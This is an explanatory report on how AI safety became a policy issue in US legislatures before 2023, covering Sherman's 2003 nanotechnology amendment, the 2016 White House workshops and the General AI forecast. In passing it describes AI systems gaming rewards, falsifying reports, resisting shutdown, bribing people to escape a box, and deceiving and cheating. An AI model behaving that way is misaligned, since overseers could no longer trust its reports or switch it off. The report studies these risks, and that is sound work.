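# How AI Safety Became a Policy Issue in US Legislatures Before 2023

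## What AI safety meant and how an issue reaches a legislature's agenda

AI safety is work on preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Definitions of AI vary, but in *Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing for members of Congress, Harris (2021) describes it broadly as computer systems that behave in ways people usually think require intelligence, such as learning and solving problems. The idea that such systems might surpass people entered US federal law in 2003, through one clause of a statute on nanotechnology. Over the next nineteen years, the idea reached White House reports, congressional hearings, a national commission and state capitols.

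Legislative attention to AI safety did not lead to general regulation. The Congressional Research Service, which does nonpartisan research for Congress, found in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that even by mid-2025 no federal law gave an agency broad power over how companies develop or use AI. The activity between 2003 and 2022 was mostly agenda-setting, the contest over which problems and solutions officials attend to.

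### Safety, ethics and national security

Officials in these years often grouped at least three separate worries together as "the risks of AI", though each calls for different laws.

An AI safety problem could arise if an electricity company gave an AI system control of part of its grid and instructed it to keep costs down. The system might cut power to a district with a hospital because doing so saved money, and the engineers might be unable to override it in time. A safety law might require the company to test the system beforehand and keep a manual override. AI safety also covers misuse, such as using a system to help make a chemical weapon. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill along these lines that would have required developers of certain very large AI models to test them before release, but the governor vetoed it. Many people who worked on AI safety cared most about catastrophic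 risk, meaning harm to a whole society or to humanity, and its extreme case, existential risk. They often connected these risks with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks, which nobody had built.

In policy debates, the term "AI ethics" covered bias, privacy, civil rights and accountability in systems already in use. For example, police might arrest the wrong man because face-recognition software matched him to a photograph. A law addressing this might forbid arrests based on a match alone, or require outside audits of how often the software errs for different groups of people.

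For national security officials, the harm is that a rival's army fields software that finds targets faster than American software can, and the United States loses a battle or a deterrent. The natural remedies are research money, more engineers and limits on what the rival can buy. These measures mostly speed up American AI, while a safety law may well slow it down, so a legislator who wants both faces a conflict.

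AI safety overlaps with other policy concerns. A fatal crash of a self-driving car is a safety matter under the definition above because it is an accident, but critics of the technology also cite such crashes as ethical scandals. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, sorted the contents of 63 federal AI documents from 2016 to 2020 into categories, and parts of AI safety fell into several of them. Schiff grouped misuse with traditional concerns of technology policy, such as military security and the workforce. Value alignment, which is roughly the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to, was grouped with bias and inequality. A category labelled "safety" fell between these two groups, with privacy and trust.

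Schiff also looked for three issue frames, or ways of presenting a subject that pick out what matters about it. The frames were innovation, ethics and geopolitics, and Schiff found all three in 36 of the 63 documents. Safety was not one of the frames. The result should be treated with caution because one researcher devised the scheme and one person did the coding. It still fits a pattern that matters later, in which people who wanted officials to think about loss of control usually had to present it as part of another issue.

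Official definitions of "safety" can also be much narrower than the one used in this report. The Congressional Research Service quotes the International Organization for Standardization's definition, which says a safe AI system does not, "under defined conditions", endanger life, health, property or the environment. This definition suits an industrial robot, whose makers can specify the conditions in advance, but fits poorly with deliberate misuse or behavior that a system's makers didn't foresee.

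### The multiple streams framework

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon offered an influential explanation of why officials take up some concerns and leave others alone for decades. It is now called the multiple streams framework. *Travelling Far and Wide?* (Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer, 2022) traces much of it to the "garbage can" model, an older theory of organisations in which people with a solution look for a problem to apply it to at least as often as people with a problem look for a solution.

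The framework assumes that policymakers have very little time for any one issue, often do not know what policy they want until late in the process, and work under ambiguity, which, unlike ignorance, more data cannot resolve. Data can show how often a face-recognition system errs, but it cannot settle whether AI is fundamentally a civil rights question, an arms race or an industrial hazard. People who can supply an interpretation therefore have some power over what policymakers come to want.

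Three streams of activity then run side by side, more or less independently.

In the problem stream, people try to turn a condition into a problem that government ought to solve. They may point to an indicator (a measure that officials watch, such as the unemployment rate), complaints about an existing programme, or a focusing event. In the strict definition that Schiff cites, a focusing event is sudden, fairly rare, usually harmful and confined to a particular place, like a plane crash. People worried about economic competition could cite plenty of indicators, because published rankings of countries count research output and skilled workers. People worried about loss of control over AI had no comparable measure and, before 2023, no disaster to point to, so they had to argue from what might happen.

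Even a disaster may not put an issue on a legislature's agenda. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews evidence that the effect of such a focusing event depends on whether the public already cares about the issue, whether the cause is clear and whether organised groups are ready to use the event.

In the policy stream, specialists write, criticise and recombine proposals, often for years before anybody in office is interested. The proposals that last tend to be technically workable, affordable, acceptable to other specialists and likely to win a majority. By those criteria, a commission to study AI would do better than a federal licence for building it.

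The political stream consists of who holds office, what the parties and interest groups want, and the "national mood", meaning public opinion as politicians perceive it.

An issue is most likely to rise on the agenda when a policy entrepreneur joins the streams during a policy window, a short period when officials are ready to act. Windows open in the problem stream when a crisis hits or an indicator worsens sharply, and in the political stream when a new government arrives or the mood shifts. The quality of a proposal does not open a window. Policy entrepreneurs are individuals or groups, inside or outside government, who work to attach a favoured solution to a problem officials care about. Herweg and colleagues add that at least one elected leader has to take up the idea and try to build a majority for it.

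In a hypothetical case, a research group has spent five years planning a federal office to test AI systems because its members fear loss of control. Few in Congress share the fear. Then a rival power announces a large military AI programme, and committees want to be seen responding. The group presents its testing office as a way to make sure American military AI works when soldiers need it. A senator adopts the plan, and the office goes into a bill. The plan has hardly changed, but it now officially solves a different problem, and the record of the debate might contain nothing about loss of control.

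Kingdon's account ends when an issue reaches the agenda. Later scholars added a second stage, in which a politician bargains for the votes to pass the measure, using concessions and package deals. Signé also describes a long-running complaint that the framework is so flexible that it may be more a vocabulary than a testable theory. The complaint has some merit, since a determined writer can describe almost any law as three streams meeting. The framework is most useful as a checklist: who had a proposal ready, what opened the window, and whether there is evidence that a particular person made the connection.

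### Committees, hearings and bills

Congress does most of its work in committees, and a bill's subject determines which committee gets it. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House* uses roads as an example. One House committee handles road construction, another the yearly spending on it, a third the taxes that help pay for it, and a fourth vehicle safety. Committees divide AI in the same way, with research going to the science committee, weapons to Armed Services, and consumer protection to Energy and Commerce. The House often sends one bill to several committees and puts one of them in the lead. The Senate generally sends a bill to a single committee based on the bill's predominant subject, according to the Congressional Institute, a nonprofit group.

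Past referrals also count as precedent, and in the House even a mistaken referral gives a committee jurisdiction if nobody corrects it. This made a bill's wording important for a new subject like AI, because a sponsor who described a testing programme as defence research was also choosing which members would judge it.

Committees hold hearings to gather information, and the chair has wide latitude over how to run them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026), the decision to hold a hearing is a sign that members think the subject deserves their time. A committee can hold one without a bill under consideration, and no bill has to follow. A hearing is therefore good evidence that an issue has reached the agenda, but weak evidence that it has moved any further through the legislature.

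The same caution applies to bills. Any member can introduce one, but to become law it must normally get through committee, pass both chambers in identical form and go to the president. Members have introduced hundreds of bills that mention AI since the 2017–2018 Congress. By the Congressional Research Service's count, fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, and nearly half of those were AI provisions in spending bills or the annual defence bill.

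### Money and the defence bill

Congress normally acts twice before an agency can spend money on a programme. An authorisation creates the programme or sets its rules, and may name a sum. A separate appropriation lets the agency draw on the Treasury. Saturno (2023), in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, stresses that an authorisation provides no funding by itself. In 2017, for example, Congress authorised ten million dollars for a Defense Department cybersecurity scholarship programme (Chuzi, 2020, *Defense Lawmaking*), but the department still needed an appropriation before it could pay anyone. A statute that authorises AI safety research may therefore lead to very little research if no appropriation follows.

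Congress has let many of its authorising laws lapse, and it funds the programmes anyway. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly bill that sets policy for the armed forces, is the main exception. Congress has enacted one for 65 fiscal years in a row, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). It does so out of political habit, but journalists and lawyers call the bill "must-pass". Chuzi points out that the label is odd when Congress so readily does without other authorisations.

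Because the NDAA nearly always passes, members add measures to it that would otherwise fail. Thornberry (2021), a former chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, sounds uneasy about this in *The National Defense Authorization Act*. Unrelated subjects had been rare only a few years earlier, but by 2019 the act contained paid parental leave for federal employees. House members filed 355 amendments for floor debate on the bill for fiscal year 2016, and the Rules Committee allowed 135. For fiscal year 2021, they filed 752 and the committee allowed 407. Ironically, Congress first separated authorisations from appropriations in the nineteenth century partly to stop members attaching controversial riders to spending bills that had to pass.

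A measure proposed for the defence bill can still be blocked before the final vote. In the House committee, a member whose amendment touches another committee's territory must first bring a letter from that committee's chair waiving its claim. Negotiators for the two chambers can later remove a provision. After that, an opponent can stop it only by voting against the whole bill, so a vote for the NDAA is not reliable evidence of a member's view of an AI clause in it. The practice of adding AI measures to the NDAA has continued beyond the period covered here. Bloomberg Government's *Year-End Defense Bill Lures Lobbyists Looking to Hitch a Ride* (2025) quotes a technology lobbyist who compared that year's NDAA to the last train out of the station for members with AI bills.

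The executive branch supplies much of the material for the NDAA. Each cycle begins with the president's budget request and a set of legislative proposals from the administration. Congress also orders reports from agencies, either in the statute or in the committee report that accompanies it. Instructions in a committee report are not legally binding, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) notes that officials generally follow them. An agency's report gives committee staff definitions, a list of problems and often recommendations that they can turn into bill text. Congress can also write executive policy into statute more directly. President Trump launched the American AI Initiative by executive order in 2019, and Congress made it law in the NDAA for fiscal year 2021.

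### Timeline, 2003 to 2022

- **December 2003:** President Bush signs a nanotechnology law with a clause on AI that exceeds human capacity.
- **October 2016:** The White House publishes *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*.
- **November 2016:** A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing titled "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence".
- **August 2018:** Congress creates the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence through the NDAA.
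- **August 2018:** California's legislature endorses the Asilomar AI Principles, a list drawn up by AI researchers and others.
- **Early 2019:** Georgetown University opens the Center for Security and Emerging Technology.
- **January 2021:** The National AI Initiative Act becomes law inside the NDAA, over President Trump's veto.
- **December 2022:** President Biden signs an NDAA containing the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act.

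## Superhuman AI in Congress before 2016

In February 2003, Sherwood Boehlert, the New York Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, introduced a bill to fund and coordinate federal research on nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. The bill called for research on "societal and ethical concerns" but did not mention AI. The final act, which President Bush signed in December, included a clause on AI more capable than people.

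### The hearing of 9 April 2003

In 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* magazine that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make humans an endangered species. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) then introduced a wide audience to the idea of tiny self-copying robots that hunt people. *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), the transcript of the House Science Committee's hearing, shows that several members worried more about the public's reaction to nanotechnology than about such robots. They did not want people to reject it as they had genetically modified food, which European countries were refusing to buy.

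The four witnesses who testified were Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on AI; Vicki Colvin, a chemist who directed a nanotechnology centre at Rice University; Langdon Winner, a political theorist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute; and Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the long-term effects of nanotechnology.

Most of what the committee heard about machine intelligence came from Kurzweil's written statement. He estimated the combined capacity of all human brains at about 10<sup>26</sup> calculations per second, a figure that would hardly change. Machine capacity was growing exponentially, at a rising rate, and he expected it to far exceed human capacity well before 2050. Intelligence would also require software, which Kurzweil expected to get by scanning the brain and copying its methods. He thought competition would keep companies developing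 more intelligent machines, and wrote that to stop the process "we would have to repeal capitalism". At his own speech-recognition firm, each slightly more intelligent version outsold the last, and the firm could not give away versions two generations old.

Kurzweil raised the possibility of losing control when, summarising Joy, he asked who could be sure that robots cleverer than people would stay "reliably friendly to mere humans". His main reply was that people would merge with their machines, so the new intelligence would still count as human. He described precautions against runaway nanorobots, such as making each device fetch an encrypted code from a central server before it could copy itself, but he proposed nothing comparable for an intelligent machine with aims of its own.

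Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, spent almost all of his five minutes on this subject. He called intelligence "the most explosive thing in the universe", because human intelligence had produced the atomic bomb. He recalled the Neanderthals meeting the first modern humans, and wondered whether the next intelligence would be humanity's offspring or its competitor. He asked each witness how many years it would take any branch of nanotechnology to produce an intelligence beyond that of any known human. He advised them to choose a number so large that nobody could hold them to it, because the members would forget the answers within a decade.

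Kurzweil answered 26 years and Colvin said 45. Winner replied, "Actually, I hope never", and questioned why public money should go towards a race of "post-humans". Peterson said 25 to 30 years and added that she was surprised to hear the question in that room.

In the published text of a later speech, *Engineered Intelligence* (2007), Sherman overstated how far the witnesses had agreed. He said the "consensus of experts" at the hearing was that within roughly 25 years a computer would pass the Turing Test, in which a person exchanging text messages cannot tell the machine from a human, and would exceed human intelligence. In the transcript, two of the four witnesses gave a figure near 25 years, one gave almost twice that, and one declined to give a date. Sherman's question had covered genetic engineering as well as computers, and it had not mentioned the Turing Test. He had also invited safe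 guesses, so the numbers were hardly careful forecasts. When another member pressed Colvin later in the hearing, she called such possibilities too distant to study with any great accuracy.

### From amendment to statute

On 1 May, the committee amended the bill to add "the possible development of nonhuman intelligence" to the societal and ethical concerns that the programme had to address. Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003) credits Sherman with sponsoring the amendment, as does a list of amendments in SpaceNews. The text appears in the committee's report, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003).

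A second passage in the amended bill ordered a study of safe nanotechnology. The topics included self-replicating machines, "defensive technologies", "human brain extenders" and the use of nanotechnology in developing AI. In his statement, Kurzweil had described nanorobots as "brain extenders" and discussed most of the other topics. Whoever drafted the list was probably working from his testimony, though the only evidence for this is the overlap in wording.

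Sherman also proposed requiring that 5 percent of the nanotechnology budget go to research on the technology's effects on society. Colvin and Kurzweil had both recommended setting aside 3 to 5 percent, as the Human Genome Project had done for genetics. The House bill authorised $2.36 billion over three years, so his amendment would have reserved about $118 million. Some members had little patience with such research. At the April hearing, Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, had complained about putting "sociology and literature majors" in charge of engineers' goals. The committee accepted Sherman's language on nonhuman intelligence but, after a lively argument the same day, voted down the 5 percent requirement.

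The House debated the nanotechnology bill for almost three hours, focusing on the technology's possible effects on society, according to the American Institute of Physics' *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003). Negotiators then agreed on a common text with the Senate, which Congress passed in November and the president signed on 3 December.

The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* requires the federal nanotechnology programme to ensure that researchers and officials consider "ethical, legal, environmental, and other appropriate societal concerns" as the technology develops. Those concerns include the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence, and its use "in developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". This provision fairly clearly derives from Sherman's amendment, although the statute does not record who chose the final wording.

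That wording is narrower than Sherman's. It covers superhuman AI only where nanotechnology helps to produce it, so a dangerous program running on ordinary computers might fall outside the clause altogether. (Kurzweil would have had an answer to this. He had told the committee that by some definitions the features on ordinary computer chips were already small enough to count as nanotechnology.)

The act also required little. It provides for a research programme on societal concerns, related activities at nanotechnology centres, and public discussions, but it reserves no money for the AI part and names no agency to lead on it. An official with a limited budget could reasonably have spent it all on testing whether nanoparticles in sunscreen were toxic, the kind of question Colvin had urged the committee to put first. The act kept the study of safe nanotechnology as a one-time review by the National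 Research Council, the research arm of the National Academy of Sciences. The council was to assess the need for standards or guidelines on six topics, the last of which was AI.

Probably no agency did much with the AI wording. Sherman had good reason to publicize any result, but in his later speech he cited the 2003 hearing without mentioning the clause that came out of it, and he was still urging someone to start work on the problem. The clause was still in the statute at the end of 2022.

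### Sherman's argument

Sherman gave the speech in December 2007 at a conference on healthcare technology. He revised the published text in October 2013, so some of the wording may come from the revision rather than the original speech. The subtitle, "Creating a Successor Species", repeats a phrase Winner had used as a warning at the hearing.

Sherman begins by predicting that people will use intelligent computers to design more intelligent computers, which will be better still at designing their successors. He does not claim to know whether this self-improvement ends in the murderous HAL of *2001* or the earnest android Data of *Star Trek*.

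Sherman then disputes the common reassurance that a malevolent computer would be stuck in a box and unable to affect the world. He argues that it could bribe somebody to act for it, since some people would "sell hands to the Beelzebub, in return for a good stock tip".

In the most original part of the speech, Sherman distinguishes intelligence from what he calls ambition, which is a survival instinct together with a desire to change the world in order to survive and usually to spread. He says his washing machine does not seem to care whether he turns it off, but his pet mouse does. A computer might be brilliant and still lack ambition, like the washing machine. Living things have ambition because microbes that made no effort to survive left no descendants. Sherman was therefore at least as uneasy about engineered animals with enlarged brains as he was about computers.

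Because of this distinction, he had urged the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military, to develop computers that were as useful as possible while avoiding self-awareness, "or at least ambition". He does not report any answer.

Many people who work on AI safety would now find the distinction less reassuring than Sherman hoped. A machine may not need a survival instinct to resist being switched off. If its task is to keep a warehouse stocked, and it understands that it can't do this while it is off, the task alone gives it a reason to stay on. Real systems might not reason this way, but leaving out ambition would be much harder than leaving out a component, and nobody knew how to build what Sherman was asking DARPA for.

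He was more hopeful about the time available to prepare. The atomic bomb came six years after Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt, and peaceful uses of nuclear technology came later. He expected engineered intelligence to bring its benefits first and its dangers gradually, over decades, but he feared that philosophers and the public would waste that time.

### Why the idea did not spread

In the multiple streams framework, the nanotechnology bill was an open policy window, and Sherman was a policy entrepreneur who used it to get his concern into federal law within eight months of the hearing. The Senate subcommittee's hearing on AI came more than thirteen years after that hearing, in November 2016, and several things were missing in between.

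Nobody had given the committee a proposal for what considering superhuman AI would involve, beyond studying it. Winner, by contrast, had asked the committee for panels of ordinary citizens to examine new technologies, and could point to a National Science Foundation programme that was already paying for experiments with them. The committee's version of the bill did not include his idea, but the final act names "citizens' panels" and "consensus conferences", both terms he had used. An official who read that part of the law would have known what to organise.

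Sherman also had no organised group of experts supporting him. The committee had invited specialists in nanotechnology and its effects on society, and none of them came to argue for research on controlling intelligent machines. Kurzweil took superhuman AI seriously but thought it inevitable and mostly welcome. Winner objected to the whole enterprise and wanted the public to have a say in it. Colvin had her own research agenda, on health and the environment, and a centre already working on it.

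No committee in Congress was clearly responsible for superhuman AI. The Science Committee had authority over research, but it considered AI only as an item in a bill about something else, and it had no AI work left once that bill became law. Sherman later chaired a House subcommittee on nonproliferation. He compared AI to nuclear and biological weapons, which he called the only other technologies that threatened humanity's existence, but the subcommittee's work still did not include computers.

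The distant timescale surely also made it harder to keep superhuman AI on the agenda, since House members face election every two years. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because Kurzweil estimated that self-replicating nanorobots were also decades away, and Congress put them at the top of the list for the National Research Council's study. In 2003 the robots were the subject of a bestselling novel and the industry was anxious about its reputation, so members could treat a study of them as a way to maintain public support for nanotechnology. Congress included superhuman AI in the act on the same basis, but there was no comparable public alarm to keep it on the agenda afterwards. It is impossible to tell from a single case which of these factors mattered most.

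Sherman continued to pursue the issue. His office has published an undated description of a bill, *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*. The description cites *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book published in September 2025, as a recent bestseller, so the proposal dates from late 2025 or later. The bill would fund research grants and set up a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that writes voluntary technical standards. The programme would develop ways to monitor AI systems for self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation and self-replication, and to prevent these traits.

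The comparison to Neanderthals reappears, and the proposal is again ambitious. The office says that "virtually no research" addresses the danger, which is hard to reconcile with its own reference to findings in *Nature* about AI models that deceive and cheat. But the bill has much of what the 2003 clause lacked. It defines a task and assigns it to an agency, and a specialist, Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, helped develop the bill.

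## The White House workshops and reports of 2016

By 2016, several organisations existed largely to call for research on controlling intelligent machines. That summer, the White House asked the public how government should prepare for AI. The responses informed a report that defined artificial general intelligence for officials and argued that it did not yet warrant much concern.

The work took place in the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president. Ed Felten, a computer scientist who was deputy US chief technology officer, led it with Terah Lyons, a policy adviser. Felten also co-chaired a new subcommittee on AI, whose members came from twenty departments and agencies, including the CIA and the Social Security Administration. Between 24 May and 7 July, OSTP and its partners held five public workshops: in Seattle on law and governance, in Washington on social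 good, in Palo Alto on emerging uses of AI, in Pittsburgh on safety and control, and in New York on economic effects. More than 2,000 people attended in person, according to the resulting report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

OSTP also invited written comments through its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which appeared on 27 June with a deadline of 22 July and a limit of 2,000 words. In September, Felten and Lyons (2016) released 161 responses from individuals, academics, nonprofits and companies. The number of respondents was slightly lower, because the published collection, OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), lists one person's three-part message as three responses and prints the submission from X, formerly Google X, twice. Many entries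 are very short. A truck driver warned that AI research would automate the driver's job, and another respondent urged the government to use "Clarke's three laws", presumably meaning Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.

### The Carnegie Mellon workshop

The Pittsburgh event was held at Carnegie Mellon University, which ran a technical meeting on 27 June and, with OSTP, a public workshop on 28 June. The university's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) explains what the organisers meant by safety, using the example of a driverless car passing through a highway construction zone on a rainy night. The task becomes harder if the car's software keeps changing as it learns, and harder still if the car meets other systems that are also learning.

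The organisers had a commercial reason to care about safety. They wrote that many technical leaders believed doubts about safety were now the main limit on putting AI to use. In *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control* (Spice, 2016), William Scherlis, who organised the public workshop, said that safety work should, if anything, make AI engineers more productive. On this view, safety and speed hardly conflicted, and a government that wanted more AI had good reason to want safer AI.

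The programme, Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016), lists three speakers on the first day who dealt with longer-term questions: Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology; and Dario Amodei of Google Brain, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The public day included Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, and Jason Matheny, who directed the agency that funds research for the intelligence services and later worked in the Biden White House. Mallah and Amodei were not on the public day's programme.

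One attendee, who was worried about long-term control of AI, published notes on both days. The notes are partial because the attendee selected remarks on that subject and spoke to only about a dozen people from outside organisations concerned with existential risk. They still help show how the audience received the idea of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

By this account, Horvitz brought the subject up himself and said scientists would have to engage with it, which amused the audience. Mallah argued that a system whose values differed even slightly from people's on a single dimension could do great harm. The audience listened politely, and nobody asked him about it in the panel discussion afterward. A government contractor told the attendee he was glad the government wasn't worried.

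Amodei took a position between the two camps. He regarded the long-term dangers as extreme cases of ordinary accidents and thought it too early to work on them directly. He believed that reducing them should start with making current systems safe. Dietterich said that AI researchers had paid too little attention to safety, and that systems needed ways to cope with things their designers had left out of the model. Matheny was interested in rare events with very high stakes, for which an intelligence agency has little data to learn from. He also wanted benchmarks for measuring progress in AI, which he considered important for global security.

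Several officials and researchers were more afraid of the public's reaction to an accident than of losing control of a machine. Andrew Moore, the university's dean of computer science, warned that a single accident could halt research that would save many lives. Andrew Grotto of the National Security Council compared AI to genetically modified crops in Europe, a comparison that members of the House Science Committee had made for nanotechnology in 2003. In both cases, fear of a backlash gave officials a reason to fund safety research but also made them wary of anyone who talked about catastrophe. The attendee suspected that most people there knew the long-term argument only from alarming newspaper articles.

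### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Amodei's talk drew on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper he had posted that June with Chris Olah and four other researchers. The paper describes five ways a cleaning robot might go wrong.

- **Negative side effects:** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean the room. Its designers need to prevent such damage without listing every object that it must leave alone.
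- **Reward hacking:** The designers reward the robot when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision or covers the mess up.
- **Scalable oversight:** The robot should throw away a sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone. Its owner can't check every decision, so it has to learn the difference from occasional answers.
- **Safe exploration:** The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but must never try putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet.
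- **Distributional shift:** The robot learned to clean on a factory floor, and some of its habits are dangerous in an office.

All of these problems can occur in machines less intelligent than a person, but most would become more serious in more capable ones. If a robot covers up a mess to earn its reward, someone has to clean the room again, but if the software that runs a power grid learns to falsify its fault reports for the same reason, engineers may not find out until the grid fails.

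People who disagreed about superintelligence could therefore agree on this list. In its response to OSTP, X called the five topics "the right technical challenges" for companies that wanted to build safer products. Google and the Future of Life Institute endorsed the paper in separate responses, and the National Science and Technology Council quoted all five problems in its report. The list met two of Kingdon's criteria for proposals that last, since it was technically workable and other specialists accepted it, whereas Sherman had no comparable list in 2003.

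The broad appeal had a drawback for people mainly concerned about loss of control. An agency could fund research on the cleaning robot and report that it was funding AI safety without ever considering what would happen if the machine were smarter than its owners.

### The written responses

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian nonprofit that studies how to control advanced AI. Its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reprints parts of the responses that discussed long-term risk. MIRI chose the excerpts for their relevance to its own concerns, so they show what respondents argued but not how common each view was among the 161 responses.

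MIRI's staff sent two of the responses. Nate Soares, who much later helped with Sherman's bill, wrote that researchers feared a system would pursue its programmed goals "all too well" when those goals differed from what its designers had intended. This worry, he wrote, had little to do with films in which a machine becomes conscious and rebels. His colleague Andrew Critch criticised machine-learning researchers for often building something and seeing what happens. He thought that before anyone built a superintelligent machine, AI researchers would need to act more like computer security specialists, who spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems.

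Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had drawn wide attention to the subject, replied for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He offered four research topics that he described as "shovel ready": scalable oversight, reward hacking, interruptibility and value learning. Interruptibility means keeping a machine from resisting people who try to switch it off. Value learning means inferring what people want from what they do, even though people often act against their own preferences. OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, made a milder request. Ian Goodfellow wrote that public money could help researchers begin on such problems early, before serious failures occurred.

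AAAI said in its response that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence of the kind Bostrom described. It said that successes on narrow tasks, such as a program's recent win against a champion at the board game Go, had misled the public into thinking that machines already had general intelligence. AAAI asked the government not to curtail research because of "false perceptions of threat".

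The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, was more dismissive, writing that people who fear rogue AI misunderstand the technology by assuming machines can become sentient. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, advised officials to stop discussing doomsday scenarios in public and leave them to "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". It wanted regulators not to intervene until harm became realistic enough to justify it.

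The Chamber's objection did not answer the safety argument, since Soares had expressly denied that the danger depended on consciousness, and the cleaning robot that hides the mess isn't sentient either. Niskanen objected that nobody had quantified the risk, and that alarm about an unmeasured risk could produce careless regulation that delayed real benefits. This was harder to answer, and MIRI had no number to offer. Its supporters could say only that research cost little compared with the possible loss, and that a government which waited for clear evidence of this harm might get that evidence too late.

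The two sides were much closer on what the government should do. MIRI recommended against broad regulation and asked for research on safety and control. The Chamber also opposed broad regulation and supported basic research on safety and bias. Niskanen quoted the Future of Life Institute's call for safety research with approval. AAAI, though sceptical, went further towards regulation than MIRI. It wanted a funded discipline of AI safety engineering, and it suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of machine decisions in some settings. Its example was high-speed financial trading, where programs already acted faster than people could follow.

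People outside the specialist nonprofits also worried about advanced AI. Manuel Beltran of Boeing told OSTP that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". But no substantial group in these excerpts asked for a law against AGI, and the council could truthfully report that commenters generally thought broad regulation of AI was inadvisable for the time being.

### General AI and the forecast

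The White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* on 12 October. Its formal author was the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government. The council defined General AI, its preferred term for AGI, as a "notional future AI system" whose apparently intelligent behaviour is "at least as advanced as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks". Legislators later copied much of this wording into bills.

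The definition describes what a system can do and leaves open how it works or whether it is conscious, so people who disagreed about the nature of machine minds could still use it. It was also demanding, since a system that outperformed every human scientist but couldn't understand a joke might not qualify, even though it could already be dangerous.

The council saw a "broad chasm" between General AI and Narrow AI, which handles particular tasks such as translation or image recognition. It agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that General AI would not arrive "for at least decades". In the covering letter, the president's science adviser and the chief technology officer called human-level general intelligence very unlikely within 20 years.

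The evidence in the report was weaker than this suggests. A footnote shows that experts disagreed widely, with predictions ranging from 2030 to "centuries from now". The council also cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded thought General AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040. Someone who gives it even odds by 2040 would probably not call it very unlikely by 2036. A review of past technology forecasts, also cited by the council, found that those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely more accurate than a coin flip. The research plan that the White House released alongside the report says there is "no general consensus" on the date, though most researchers thought it was decades away.

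The council's 20-year forecast runs until 2036, but the gap between narrow and general systems has shrunk much faster than it expected. The council imagined a possible milestone on the way to General AI: a model that learned to translate English into Spanish and could then quickly pick up Chinese-to-French translation or Russian poetry. By late 2026, ordinary language models had been doing all of these for years.

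### The argument that the policies are the same

The council did not rule out superintelligence. It described the same cycle of self-improvement that Sherman had, and it acknowledged that in the worst case humanity could become extinct. But it concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy". It explained why in one dense paragraph, which can be set out in four steps.

1. If the fears are justified, the best preparation is to tackle the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already causes, while funding research on more capable systems and how to manage them.
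2. If the fears are not justified, the government should do these things anyway, because the present problems are real and the research is worth having.
3. The right policies for the near and medium term are therefore "almost exactly the same" in both cases.
4. So the government doesn't need to decide whether the fears are justified before it sets its current policy, and they should have little influence on it.

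The last step follows from the third. A driver who always wears a seat belt doesn't need to estimate the chance of a crash before setting off. The weak point is the third step, which fails if the two cases call for different choices on even one important near-term decision.

The companion research plan contains such a decision, because it recommends pursuing research on general-purpose AI. Suppose a federal agency receives a proposal to build a system that can learn many unrelated jobs. The agency has to choose one policy for spending the money. If the fears are unfounded, it should fund the best team available and hope for quick results. If they are justified, a grant that brings General AI closer leaves less time to work out how to control it, so the agency might fund the work on control first or make the grant conditional on it.

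The council could reply that General AI was decades away, so a single grant would hardly matter, and that agencies could add conditions later if the danger came closer. That defence is reasonable, but it depends on the forecast being right and on the government noticing the danger in time.

The council did take the second point seriously, recommending that Felten's subcommittee watch for milestones and report regularly to senior officials, and that the government monitor progress in other countries. Researchers had suggested three kinds of milestone to OSTP: one system succeeding at broader and less structured tasks, one method replacing several specialised ones, or a solution to a specific technical problem such as transferring knowledge between tasks. But the council only asked companies to keep the government informed, even though it noted that competition might make them more secretive.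 If the fears were justified, a legal duty to report would have been much easier to defend, since the companies closest to a dangerous system might have the strongest commercial reasons to keep quiet.

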